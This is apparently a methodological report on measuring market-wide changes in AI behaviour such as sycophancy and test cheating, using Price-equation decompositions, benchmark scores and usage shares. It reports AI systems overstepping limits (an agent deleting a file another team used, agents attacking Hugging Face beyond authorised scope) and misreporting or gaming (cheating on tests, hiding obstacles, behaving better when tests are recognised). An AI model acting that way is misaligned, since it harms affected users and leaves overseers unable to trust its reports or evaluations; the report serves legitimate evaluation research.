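In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann came close to collecting the scores needed. They had run an experiment on AI advice, which also measured user demand, and wanted to know whether the chatbots in it were typical of the market. To find out, they used 60 standard opening messages, two for each of 30 decisions. In one pair, the user is dividing $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, and leans towards savings in one message and the fund in the other.

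Conlon and Schwardmann sent these messages, with the same system prompt, to 54 models from eight companies. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, counted how many considerations in each first reply supported the user's leaning and how many opposed it. A model's score is the average share that supported the leaning, so an even-handed model scores 50%.

Every model favoured the user's leaning, and the slight upward trend since 2024 was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Even if that trend continued, models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as the chatbots the experimenters had deliberately made more sycophantic. The judge also rated flattery and agreement, and neither showed a significant trend.

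To weight these results by use, an analyst would need each model's numerical score and exact version name. The article plots the scores on a chart by release date. Repeating the comparison would be fairly cheap because it requires only 3,240 replies, from sending 60 messages to each of 54 models.

Conlon and Schwardmann entered a score of 50% when the judge found no considerations on either side, which happened in 24.4% of cases. This rule can change a model's score between versions even when its bias stays the same. Suppose 80% of a model's considerations support the user whenever it gives any, but a quarter of its replies give none. It would score 72.5%. If the next version had the same bias but gave considerations in every reply, it would score 80%. Analysts who repeat the study should therefore report the proportion of replies without considerations for each version.

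### Cheating by agents

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures a different trait, reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on its work without doing the job as intended. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

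The score is the percentage of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows nine of the 20 models tested.

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
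| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon differ by 54.8 points, while Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra differ by only 7.2. A customer who moved from Flash to Neon would therefore see a much larger change than one who moved from Neon to Astra.

The change measured within a lineage also depends on which model is counted as the successor. If Opus 5.5 succeeds Opus 5, that lineage improved by 10 points. The successor to Gemini 3.8 Flash is less obvious from the names. Its lineage improved by 54.8 points if the successor is Neon and by 44.2 if it is Hydrogen.

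The tracker has several features that a decomposition needs. Gray Swan runs the same test on models from competing companies, dates its measurements and publishes the data under a licence that permits reuse. The tracker includes a sycophancy test, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a possible conflict of interest.

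The main limitation is that the tests don't cover every model. The cheating test includes 20 models, compared with 54 for the tests of chemical and biological misuse. A decomposition for OpenRouter would need a score for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, which had 37% of all tokens in the week ending 6 December. Without that score, the population mean could lie anywhere within a range of 37 points. Analysts should publish the percentage of use that their scores cover, and test the most-used models first.

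### Other tests repeated on successive versions

The British government's AI Security Institute used one automated monitor to measure how often five models attempted to cheat in cybersecurity tests (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview attempted it in 9.1% and 7.8%. The three OpenAI figures show no steady trend, and the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance.

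The institute also tested honesty by asking the models afterwards what they had done. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time. That rate could be a second trait score if the institute reported it for each version.

Developers also repeat their own tests across models. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This suggests a large improvement, but because the company designed the test around a known incident, Astra may still exceed its scope in less familiar situations.

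OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. These two traits should be scored separately, because a model could improve its handling of unsafe requests simply by refusing more of everything. OpenAI tested both models on challenging requests from real use and from people trying to provoke failures, so the results don't measure how often either model refuses in ordinary use.

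There is less to report on political lean. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Gray Swan's tracker includes a test for ideological bias. A decomposition would need a score that gives the direction of the bias, such as left or right, because the amount alone couldn't show a shift from one side to the other.

We should not join scores from different tests into one series. The AI Security Institute reports 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gray Swan reports 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The first test uses cybersecurity tasks and the second ordinary ones, so we can't tell how much of the apparent 11.5-point improvement comes from the models.

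Studies that use the same tasks can still report very different rates of cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites earlier audits of Cybench, a collection of cybersecurity tasks, that found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Its own study of 22 models found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. The studies covered different models and used different methods, and the 0.3% figure is a share of all logs, not just successful runs. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that its own cheating figures reflect what its current tool detects and are not absolute claims about any model.

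### Withdrawn models and unannounced updates

If a developer withdrew a model before anyone tested it, the usage data will contain a version with no score. Leaving it out and scaling up the other versions' usage shares can change the result considerably. In the earlier four-lineage example, C had 20% of use and a score of 30 before it disappeared. Without C, the earlier mean would be 16.25 instead of 19, and the population mean would fall by 2.45 points instead of 5.2.

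It is better to keep version C in the calculation and give a range. If C's score could plausibly be from 10 to 40, the fall is between 1.2 and 7.2 points. Giving C its successor's score would be worse, because that would assume the developer changed nothing.

The only full solution is to test each version while it is available, preferably in the week of its release. A notice period of 30 or 90 days leaves time for a final test, but OpenAI gave no notice when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Developers can sometimes still use a model after it leaves a consumer app, so a late test is possible, though it may not reproduce the app's settings.

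Updates under an unchanged name are harder to notice. In spring 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model overly flattering. A monthly record of model names would show GPT-4o throughout, even though its behaviour had changed and then changed back.

If a model is updated without announcement, an analyst who tested it only once would enter the same score at both dates. For example, if a lineage has 40% of use and the update lowers its score from 20 to 12, the calculation would miss 3.2 points of within-lineage change.

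To catch these updates, analysts can run a small, fixed part of the test every week on the most-used models. If one model's score jumps and stays at the new level, they should run the full test and record a new version from that date. The weekly run should also include an open-weight model on their own computer, with fixed weights and settings. If its score jumps at the same time, the fault is probably in the test.

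### When the judge changes

Replacing the judge model, changing its instructions or correcting the scoring rules usually shifts many models' scores at once. The AI Security Institute revised its monitor several times to reduce false accusations, and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified. Such revisions improve a test, but scores from before and after them are not comparable.

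The solution is to keep every reply and mark them all again with the new judge. This works even for withdrawn models, because marking needs only their old replies. If those replies no longer exist, running the old and new judges on the same recent replies gives an estimate of how their scores differ. But applying a single correction to all the old scores is safe only if that difference is about the same for every model.

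Human ratings help show whether a judge is reliable. Conlon and Schwardmann had research assistants rate 160 conversations from their experiment. The judge agreed with the assistants 79% of the time on whether the chatbot had raised a particular consideration, and the assistants agreed with each other 73% of the time. This supports using the judge for that measure, but the experiment used only two OpenAI models, so the check can't show whether the judge scores all eight companies' models by the same standard. For a decomposition, people should rate replies from every major lineage, because a judge that scores one of them too harshly distorts the sorting term.

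A judge can also become less accurate without changing, if misbehaviour is harder to detect in newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a judge catches 90% of an old version's cheating but only 60% of the new version's, a true rate of 20% in both versions would appear to fall from 18% to 12%. Human checks should therefore be done separately for each version and include replies that the judge has cleared.

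Some tests don't need a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds opportunities to cheat to a set of computer tasks, and software can automatically detect when a model takes them. This removes the judge's errors, but it can miss forms of cheating that the designer didn't anticipate. It works better for actions such as opening a forbidden file than for flattery, which a judge has to interpret.

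### The tested model and the product people use

A consumer app has its own system prompt, tools and safeguards, so it can behave differently from the API version that most researchers test. The difference can be large in security tests. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests run with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and warns that the results don't reflect public deployment.

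If the app and API versions of a model give different scores, each score should be matched with usage data for the same route. API scores suit OpenRouter's traffic, while a decomposition based on a consumer survey needs app scores. Conlon and Schwardmann included one set of replies from ChatGPT itself alongside their API results. A similar check for each major app would show whether the gap is the same for all lineages. If the gap differs between lineages, using API scores for app users will distort the sorting term, and if it changes over time, using them will also distort the within-lineage term.

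The system prompt alone can matter more than the choice of model. Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbots more sycophantic by adding one sentence to the system prompt, which told the chatbots to help users feel confident in their leaning and reasons. The chatbots were then more sycophantic than all 54 models in the market comparison.

Prompts can reduce a trait too. Kouremetis found that cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean failure. But four models cheated more under stricter instructions, so we can't correct for a different prompt by shifting every score by the same number of points.

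Analysts should test each version twice, once with a common neutral prompt and once with the product's default prompt, if they can obtain or reproduce it. The population mean should use the product score, because it reflects what users encounter. The neutral score helps explain changes in the product score. If only the product score changes, the developer probably changed the prompt or other product settings rather than the model's weights.

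OpenAI's latest models show why both scores are useful. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the technical report published with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, has a section on "blocker deception", a failure to be honest about obstacles to a task. In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. People who use the models through Codex may therefore see less of this behaviour than a test without those instructions would suggest.

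### Models that recognise a test

A test also gives a misleading score if the model notices it and behaves better than usual. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. A year later, OpenAI named such awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. The problem seems to be growing, since the GPT-6.2 system card reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra (reviewed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

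For a trait such as cheating, suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it does in normal use. If it recognises a fraction r of tests, its measured score is:

Measured score = (1 − r) × true score

Two versions in a lineage might both cheat in 20% of real tasks but never in tests they recognise. If the older one recognises 10% of tests and the newer one recognises half, their measured cheating rates are 18% and 10%. The lineage appears to improve by 8 points, although users would notice no difference. The whole error is in the within-lineage term, so developers get credit for an improvement that didn't happen.

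If the measured score falls as later versions show more signs of recognising the test, the fall may reflect that recognition rather than a change in the trait. Analysts can report how often each version mentions that it may be in a test, and compare its behaviour in those runs with its behaviour in the rest. This check is only partial, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The two groups of runs may also differ in other ways, such as how artificial the task looks.

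More realistic tests, such as replays of tasks from real use with users' permission, should reduce the problem. Comparing test results with behaviour in actual use is better still. OpenAI's figures for the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 allow a rough comparison. Sycophancy fell by 64% in its tests and by somewhat more in real traffic. The figures agree fairly well, which suggests that most of the improvement didn't come from the model recognising the tests. But they cover only one trait in one pair of models, and the developer supplied both sets.

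Developers can make such comparisons more easily than outsiders. OpenAI now looks for signs of misaligned behaviour in all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. If the company used the same monitor for every version and published how often it found such signs in each, analysts could see whether improvements in tests also appear in use.

### What to archive

A published score is not enough for later researchers, because they can't mark it again. For each run, the archive should contain:

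- the exact version name, the date and the route, such as an API or an app
- the full prompt, including any system prompt, and settings such as how long the model may reason
- the complete reply, with any actions an agent took
- the judge's version, instructions and verdict

Efroni released all the environments and records of the agents' actions from the cheating tests, so other people can check the results or apply a different definition of cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, but outsiders then can't test models the company missed, and the series would end if the company stopped testing.

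A compromise is to divide the questions into public and private halves of similar difficulty. Anyone could run the public half on new models, while a trusted organisation ran the private half. If a new version improved much more on the public half than on the private half, its developer had probably trained it on the public questions, deliberately or by accident, and analysts should use the private score.

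## Allowing for changes in tasks and for the length of the interval

A fixed test gives every model the same tasks, but users bring different tasks to different models. Suppose two models behave identically, each giving in to false claims in 5% of programming tasks and 25% of conversations. People use one only for programming and the other only for conversation. If programming grows from 50% to 80% of use, the population mean falls from 15% to 9%.

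If we score each model on the work it actually does, the programming model scores 5 and the conversation model 25. The one-level formula then counts the whole fall as sorting:

0.3 × (5 − 15) − 0.3 × (25 − 15) = −6

The arithmetic is right, because use did move to the model with the lower score. But the two models behave alike, so nobody chose a better-behaved one.

A fixed test, half programming and half conversation, would avoid this mistake, because both models would score 15 at both dates and the mean would not change. But the test would also miss that models really did give in to people less often at the later date. To measure that change and explain it correctly, we have to separate out the effect of the **task mix**, which is how total use divides among kinds of work.

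### Adding tasks to the Price equation

Holm solved the same problem for firms in different industries by applying the Price equation twice. For AI, tasks take the place of industries. Let t be a task's share of all use and y the usage-weighted mean score on that task. The share form of the equation, applied to tasks, is:

ΔZ = ΣΔt(y − Z) + Σt'Δy

Each Δy is itself a change in a weighted mean, so the equation can split it again. Frank points out that we can repeat this step for as many nested levels as we like. With s now standing for a lineage's share of the use within one task, and z for its score on that task, the two-level equation has five terms:

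- Task mix: ΣΔt(y − Z)
- Sorting within tasks: Σt'ΣΔs(z − y)
- Within-lineage change: Σt'Σs'Δz
- Entry: Σt'Σs'(z' − y)
- Exit: −Σt'Σs(z − y)

The outer sums run over tasks and the inner sums over the lineages that handle each task. An established lineage also counts as an entrant when it takes up a task it did not handle before, so it can enter programming while continuing in conversation.

In the constructed case, each task has only one lineage, which keeps all of that task's use and never changes its score. The last four terms are therefore zero, and the task-mix term is −6.

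Most real lineages handle several tasks, which causes another problem. In this constructed example, lineage A is less sycophantic than lineage B on both tasks, and neither changes its behaviour.

| | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all use | 50% → 80% | 50% → 20% |
| A's share of the task | 20% → 10% | 80% → 70% |
| B's share of the task | 80% → 90% | 20% → 30% |
| A's score | 5 | 25 |
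| B's score | 10 | 30 |

The population mean falls from 17.5 to 12.9. The two formulas explain this fall very differently.

| | Task mix | Sorting | Within lineages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | – | −1.96 | −2.64 | −4.6 |
| Two levels | −5.1 | +0.5 | 0 | −4.6 |

Users moved to the more sycophantic lineage for both tasks, and developers changed nothing. The one-level result wrongly suggests that users moved to a better-behaved lineage and that developers improved their models. B looks better overall only because it does more programming, and both lineages seem to improve because programming makes up a growing share of their work.

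Tasks have to form the outer level. If we nest tasks within lineages instead, the equation still balances, but sorting stays at −1.96 and the other −2.64 becomes change in each lineage's own task mix. That version describes each lineage's workload, but it doesn't show whether people chose a better-behaved model for the same job.

The task-mix term measures only how much the mean changed because the work changed, so it should have its own line in the results, separate from reallocation. Developers may still have influenced that change, for example if programming's share of the work grew because models became better at it.

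### How much tasks matter for real models

Rates of sycophancy can differ widely between topics, even for one company's models. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

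Relationships made up 12% of these conversations. Suppose that share doubled, while the relative sizes of the other topics and the rate of sycophancy within every topic stayed the same. The overall rate would rise from 9% to about 11%. An analyst who saw only the two overall rates might conclude that Claude had become more sycophantic.

The task mix can also change quickly. In its March 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of sampled conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer site, between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Some students were on winter break during the February sample, and a rise in sign-ups had brought in more casual users.

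Users also choose different models for different work. On paid Claude.ai accounts, they used Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of models at the time, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. A shift from education to computing would therefore raise Opus's share of use even if nobody changed which model they used for either kind of work.

The closest thing to a two-level split of real AI use compares products instead of dates. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) rated Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its coding agent, than in its chat and Cowork products. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when producing the same kind of output, and one third came from a different mix of outputs.

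Splitting by task removes the effect of what people ask for, but the first part still combines differences in the model with differences in how people work with it. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

### What the two-level equation changed in Denmark

Holm applied both formulas to the labour productivity of Danish private firms between 1992 and 2010, leaving out firms with fewer than eight full-time workers. Because the database changed, the 1990s and the 2000s needed separate calculations. The table gives contributions to productivity growth in percentage points. Industry selection corresponds to task mix, firm selection to sorting, and learning to within-lineage change.

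| Period and formula | Industry selection | Firm selection | Learning | Entry | Exit | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999, one level | – | 1.81 | −0.22 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 3.42 |
| 1992–1999, two levels | −0.76 | 2.19 | −0.22 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 3.42 |
| 2003–2007, one level | – | 1.82 | 8.14 | −0.74 | 0.64 | 9.86 |
| 2003–2007, two levels | −2.36 | 1.99 | 8.14 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 9.86 |
| 2000–2010, one level | – | 8.11 | 6.89 | 5.21 | 2.41 | 22.61 |
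| 2000–2010, two levels | 3.34 | 4.86 | 6.89 | 6.28 | 1.23 | 22.61 |

In the 1990s, employment moved from manufacturing to services, which produce less per worker because they need more labour. The one-level formula therefore understated the effect of competition between firms. A service firm that grew because it was among the most productive in its industry could still lower the selection term, because its productivity was below the national average.

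The entry term for 2003–2007 even changes sign, because new firms were less productive than the average Danish firm but more productive than the average firm in the industries they joined. Similarly, an AI company that launched a companion app could appear to raise sycophancy in the market even if its app was less sycophantic than other companion apps.

The bias can also go the other way. Between 2000 and 2010, employment moved on balance towards more productive industries, and the one-level formula overstated firm selection. So we can't correct a one-level result for AI by adding a fixed amount for task mix.

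Learning is the same under both formulas because Holm placed each firm in a single industry. AI lineages handle many tasks, so the two formulas won't generally give the same learning term for them. In the example with lineages A and B, the one-level formula gave −2.64 points of within-lineage change when there was none.

### How finely to divide the tasks

Holm tried broader and narrower industry codes and found that selection between firms within industries tended to be stronger with narrower codes. The published results use the narrowest codes, which gave 300 industries in the earlier database and 361 in the later one.

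Broad categories can hide changes that matter. Industry selection was positive between 2000 and 2010, although the 9.5 percentage point rise in services' share of employment might have suggested it would be negative. This was apparently because, within manufacturing, low-productivity furniture making declined and high-productivity drug manufacturing grew.

"Conversation" is probably too broad a category for sycophancy. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations where users pushed back against Claude and 9% of those without pushback. If users pushed back more often, sycophancy could rise with no change in topics or models. An analyst could treat conversations with pushback as a separate task, although pushback may depend on how the model answers.

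But narrower tasks need more data. Twenty versions and ten tasks make 200 combinations, each needing a usage share and a trait score. OpenRouter's task labels come from only a small sample of its traffic, so many combinations would contain few requests. An analyst can reasonably start with the few divisions that make the largest difference to the trait, then check whether splitting the largest categories again changes the sorting term.

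Task labels must also keep the same meaning over time. Anthropic notes that Claude Code breaks coding work into smaller API calls, which its system labels as distinct tasks. If people moved the same work from a chat window to an agent, the task mix could appear to change a lot when measured by requests. Where the data exist, weighting by completed jobs or by users would reduce this problem.

Some tasks will be new at the later date and have no earlier mean score. The simplest treatment is to give each new task its own entry line, equal to its share at the later date times the difference between its score and the earlier population mean. Putting the task into an existing category would make new work look like a change in how models handle familiar work.

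### One long step or several short ones

An analyst can split a year's change in one step, or split each quarter's change and add up the results. The total is the same either way, but the terms usually differ. Holm tested this with the two-level equation on Danish productivity growth from 2000 to 2008, which totalled 16.80%.

| Steps | Industry selection | Firm selection | Learning | Entry | Exit |
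|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight years | 1.06 | 4.76 | 4.88 | 4.92 | 1.17 |
| Two of four years | −0.05 | 8.46 | 3.21 | 1.92 | 3.25 |
| Four of two years | 0.59 | 9.22 | 2.46 | 0.51 | 4.02 |
| Eight of one year | 0.17 | 17.19 | −3.67 | −1.07 | 4.18 |

For the same firms over the same years, the length of the step changes the result, though both results are arithmetically correct. With a single long step, firms' own improvement contributed slightly more to growth than movement between firms. With one-year steps, movement between firms accounted for more than all the growth, while firms on average became less productive.

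The selection term is larger when the steps are shorter, mainly because it uses each firm's productivity at the start of the step. A firm's productivity in 2000 may affect how much it grows in 2001, but it is a poor guide to growth in 2007. With yearly steps, the calculation uses up-to-date productivity.

A constructed AI example shows the same effect. B starts the year as the more sycophantic lineage and then releases a much better version.

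| | January | July | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage A | 50% of use, score 10 | 70% of use, score 10 | 50% of use, score 10 |
| Lineage B | 50% of use, score 20 | 30% of use, score 5 | 50% of use, score 5 |
| Population mean | 15 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

With a single one-year step, sorting is zero because the shares end where they began, and within-lineage change is −7.5 points. Splitting the year into two half-year steps gives −3 points for sorting and −4.5 for within-lineage change. In each half, use shifted toward the lineage that was less sycophantic at the start of that half, but the one-year step doesn't show these shifts because they cancelled out.

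Temporary changes in productivity can also inflate estimates of selection. Foster and colleagues cite strong evidence that plants with unusually high or low productivity tend to move back towards the average. If plants hire after a good year and their productivity then falls back, selection looks strong and learning looks negative. Calculating the change year by year counts this pattern every time it happens.

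Errors in employment figures have a similar effect. Suppose two identical firms each have 10 workers and produce 100 units, but the first year's records wrongly list 12 workers at one and 8 at the other. The first firm then looks less productive than the second. When the records are correct the next year, the first firm seems to have shrunk and the second to have grown. The equation gives +0.42 units per worker for selection and −0.42 for learning, although nothing has changed. With more steps, such errors have more chances to add up.

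This pattern has exceptions. In Holm's data for 1992–1998, two-year steps gave firm selection of 9.80 points, while one-year steps gave 7.15. *The fallacy in productivity decomposition* (Bruhn, Grebel and Nesta, 2023) cites earlier work in which shorter periods gave larger contributions from learning, the opposite of Holm's main result. Because the effect can vary in size and even direction, we can't use a fixed correction to convert a yearly result into a monthly one.

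### Lineages that disappear between the dates

A comparison over a long interval misses anything that arrives and fails between the two dates. In the American studies that Foster and colleagues review, plants that had entered since the earlier date accounted for 1% of employment after one year and 26% after ten. The entrants counted after ten years include only those that survived, and they have had time to improve.

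New firms in the Danish data tended to start with below-average productivity for their industry. Yearly steps included many weak newcomers that later closed, while the single eight-year step counted only new firms that were still open in 2008. This helps explain why the entry term fell from +4.92 with the eight-year step to −1.07 with yearly steps.

An AI lineage can enter and exit much faster. Suppose an established lineage scores 10 all year, and a new one that scores 40 has 20% of use in July but exits before December. The population mean is 10 in January, 16 in July and 10 in December. A one-year step shows no change. With the Diewert–Fox formula, two half-year steps show a gain of 6 points from entry, then a loss of 6 points from exit.

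Adding up the half-year results hides the episode again, because the effects of entry and exit cancel in the total. Analysts should therefore publish the results for each half-year as well as the sums, along with a chart of the population mean over time. If the failed model belonged to a continuing lineage, the same rise and fall would appear in the within-lineage term instead.

### Choosing the interval for AI

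Holm leaves open how long a step should ideally be. For AI, release cycles are a sensible guide, because a step that spans several releases can miss versions that many people used. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about three months after Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.7 was available by the end of April 2026. A quarterly step would capture most version changes in a lineage like this, while a yearly step would skip several.

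Much shorter intervals are also a problem, because users need time to respond to a release and usage varies with the day of the week. Anthropic found that personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. If personal conversations scored 25 and all others 5, the average score would rise by almost 3 points from a Friday to a Saturday with no change in any model.

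Monthly averages remove this weekly pattern if they cover whole weeks, but they don't remove seasonal changes caused by events such as school holidays or tax deadlines. Tax questions on Claude were eight times as common on 14 April 2026 as on an average day in May. Quarterly results therefore need the task-mix term, and comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier helps to show which changes are seasonal.

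A good default is to publish four quarterly steps, their sum, and a single step for the whole year. The quarterly sum better shows whether use moved towards lineages that had lower scores at the time, while the yearly step is better for comparing the market at the start and end of the year. If the sorting term differs in sign between the two calculations, the headline should give both figures.

Comparisons between periods or platforms should use steps of the same length. Holm used yearly steps to compare three parts of the Danish business cycle, which each lasted three or four years. Firm selection contributed 11.56 points in the slump of 2000–2003 and 4.52 in the expansion of 2003–2007, and the length of the steps can't explain the difference.

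Splits made over steps of different lengths don't measure the same thing, so they aren't directly comparable. A study of AI that used monthly steps might find much more sorting than one that used a single yearly step, even if both had identical data. In the Danish figures for 2000–2008, changing only the length of the step raised the share of productivity growth attributed to firm selection from 28% to 102%.

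## What can be calculated from public data today

The largest calculation possible with public data combines OpenRouter's usage shares with scores from one test. It gives only bounds, which are too wide to show whether average behaviour got better or worse. Usage shares alone are more informative, because they limit how much of a change could have come from usage shifting between model families.

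### Matching shares to scores

The sycophancy test in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* covers eight companies. Six of them had 82.0% of the tokens in OpenRouter's ranking from about November 2025, but that share is for whole companies and may include model versions the test didn't cover. The article shows each model's score only as a point on a chart, and its text reports that every model scored above 50%. If all the models those six companies had in use scored above 50%, and the other 18% of use could have had any score from 0% to 100%, the population mean was between 41% and 100%.

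The test results cannot be matched to usage data for a later date. Of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in late October 2026, six came from companies the test did not cover. The other four, two from DeepSeek and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic, were released after the article, dated May 2026.

By contrast, Gray Swan's cheating test has published scores by version but covers fewer models. The next table combines the nine scores quoted earlier with the weekly top ten at two dates. The token counts come from OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), with data to 15 September, and from the late October ranking. The top ten processed 84.3 trillion tokens in the September week and 121.4 trillion in the October week.

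| Model | Share of top-ten tokens, September | Share of top-ten tokens, October | Cheating score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 preview (Tencent) | 16.1% | 7.4% | Unknown |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (Z.ai) | 13.5% | 11.4% | Unknown |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 9.5% | 14.3% | Unknown |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, free (Nvidia) | 4.0% | 4.5% | Unknown |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 2.9% | – | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | – | 6.8% | 4.1% |
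| Ten other models, five at each date | 53.9% | 55.6% | Unknown |

The scores match 2.9% of top-ten use in September and 6.8% in October. The change in the mean has three parts:

- **Models with scores.** Gemini 3.8 Flash added 0.029 × 62.8 = 1.8 points to the September mean, and Claude Opus 5.5 added 0.068 × 4.1 = 0.3 points to the October one. The known part of the change is therefore −1.5 points.
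- **Models present at both dates.** If each kept the same score, its contribution is that score times its change in share. Together the four contribute between −10.9 points, if only the two that lost share ever cheated, and +5.3 points, if only the two that gained share did.
- **Models without scores at one date.** These contribute between −53.9 and +55.6 points.

The total lies between −66.3 and +59.4 points. Four models appear at both dates, and without using that fact the range would be −98.7 to +91.7. Linking versions across dates therefore removes about a third of the uncertainty, even when we don't know their scores. Gray Swan's other eleven scores would narrow the range further if they cover any of these models.

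The calculation also covers only the top ten models, and which models made the list changed quickly. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 had left the weekly top ten by late October, but it was still tenth in OpenRouter's ranking for the latest day.

### What shares alone can show

We can limit the effect of reallocation without knowing any model's score. If a fraction of use moves between lineages, reallocation can change the mean by at most:

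Fraction of use that moved × widest gap between scores

To find the fraction that moved, we add up the gains in share. The next table groups the same top-ten tokens by developer.

| Developer | September | October | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.3% | 43.5% | +15.2 |
| MiniMax | – | 10.4% | +10.4 |
| Anthropic | – | 6.8% | +6.8 |
| Z.ai | 13.5% | 15.6% | +2.1 |
| Nvidia | 4.0% | 4.5% | +0.5 |
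| Google | 2.9% | – | −2.9 |
| Xiaomi | 9.4% | 4.4% | −5.1 |
| OpenAI | 20.6% | 7.4% | −13.2 |
| Tencent | 21.2% | 7.4% | −13.8 |

The gains add up to 35 percentage points, so about a third of top-ten use moved between developers in roughly six weeks. If all the developers' average scores for a trait were within 20 points of each other, this shift changed the mean score by at most 7 points. Some of the shift may be temporary, since MiniMax's tokens came from a free version of a model whose use had grown more than tenfold in a week.

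Grouping versions by developer also makes a decomposition more practical. Versions present at both dates accounted for only 43% of top-ten tokens in September and 38% in October. Developers present at both dates accounted for 97% and 83%, which is enough for the Diewert–Fox formula.

The same bound applies to a single task, such as role-play. Aubakirova and colleagues give the shares of role-play tokens for three groups of models at two dates in 2025. Between May and late in the year, proprietary models fell from about 70% to 42%, Western open-weight models rose from 22% to 43%, and Chinese open-weight models rose from 8% to 15%. Since 28% of role-play use moved between groups, this shift could change the average sycophancy score by at most 2.8 points if the groups' scores differed by no more than 10 points. If we know only that scores lie between 50 and 100, the limit is 14 points.

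This role-play bound covers only movement between the three groups, not switches from one company's proprietary model to another's.

We can't extend the data to a later date just by adding a figure from another source. Tunguz (2026), an investor's blog, puts open-weight models at 69.1% of OpenRouter tokens in about June 2026, compared with the one third that Aubakirova and colleagues found in late 2025. But the later figure covers only models listed by name. If unnamed models had 10% of all tokens, the open-weight share of the total could have been anywhere from 62% to 72%.

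We can't determine the direction of sorting from shares alone either, and it may depend on the test. Gemini is the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which measures whether models give way when users dispute facts, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures different behaviours. If users moved to Gemini from the other models tested, mean sycophancy would therefore rise on SycEval and fall on ELEPHANT.

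### When part of the market is invisible

Even complete scores for OpenRouter would leave out most AI use. OpenRouter's data also exclude requests on the platform that a user or app keeps private.

The invented four-lineage market shows how much this matters. Its mean fell by 5.2 points, from 19 to 13.8. Suppose those four lineages make up only 60% of all use, and we know only that the mean score of the other 40% was between 10 and 30 at each date. Then:

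Overall change = 0.6 × (−5.2) + 0.4 × (change in the unseen mean)

The unseen mean could have fallen from 30 to 10 or risen from 10 to 30. The overall change is therefore between −3.1 − 8 = −11.1 points and −3.1 + 8 = +4.9 points, so we can't tell whether the overall mean rose or fell. With this range of scores, we could be sure it had fallen only if the unseen share were below about 21%.

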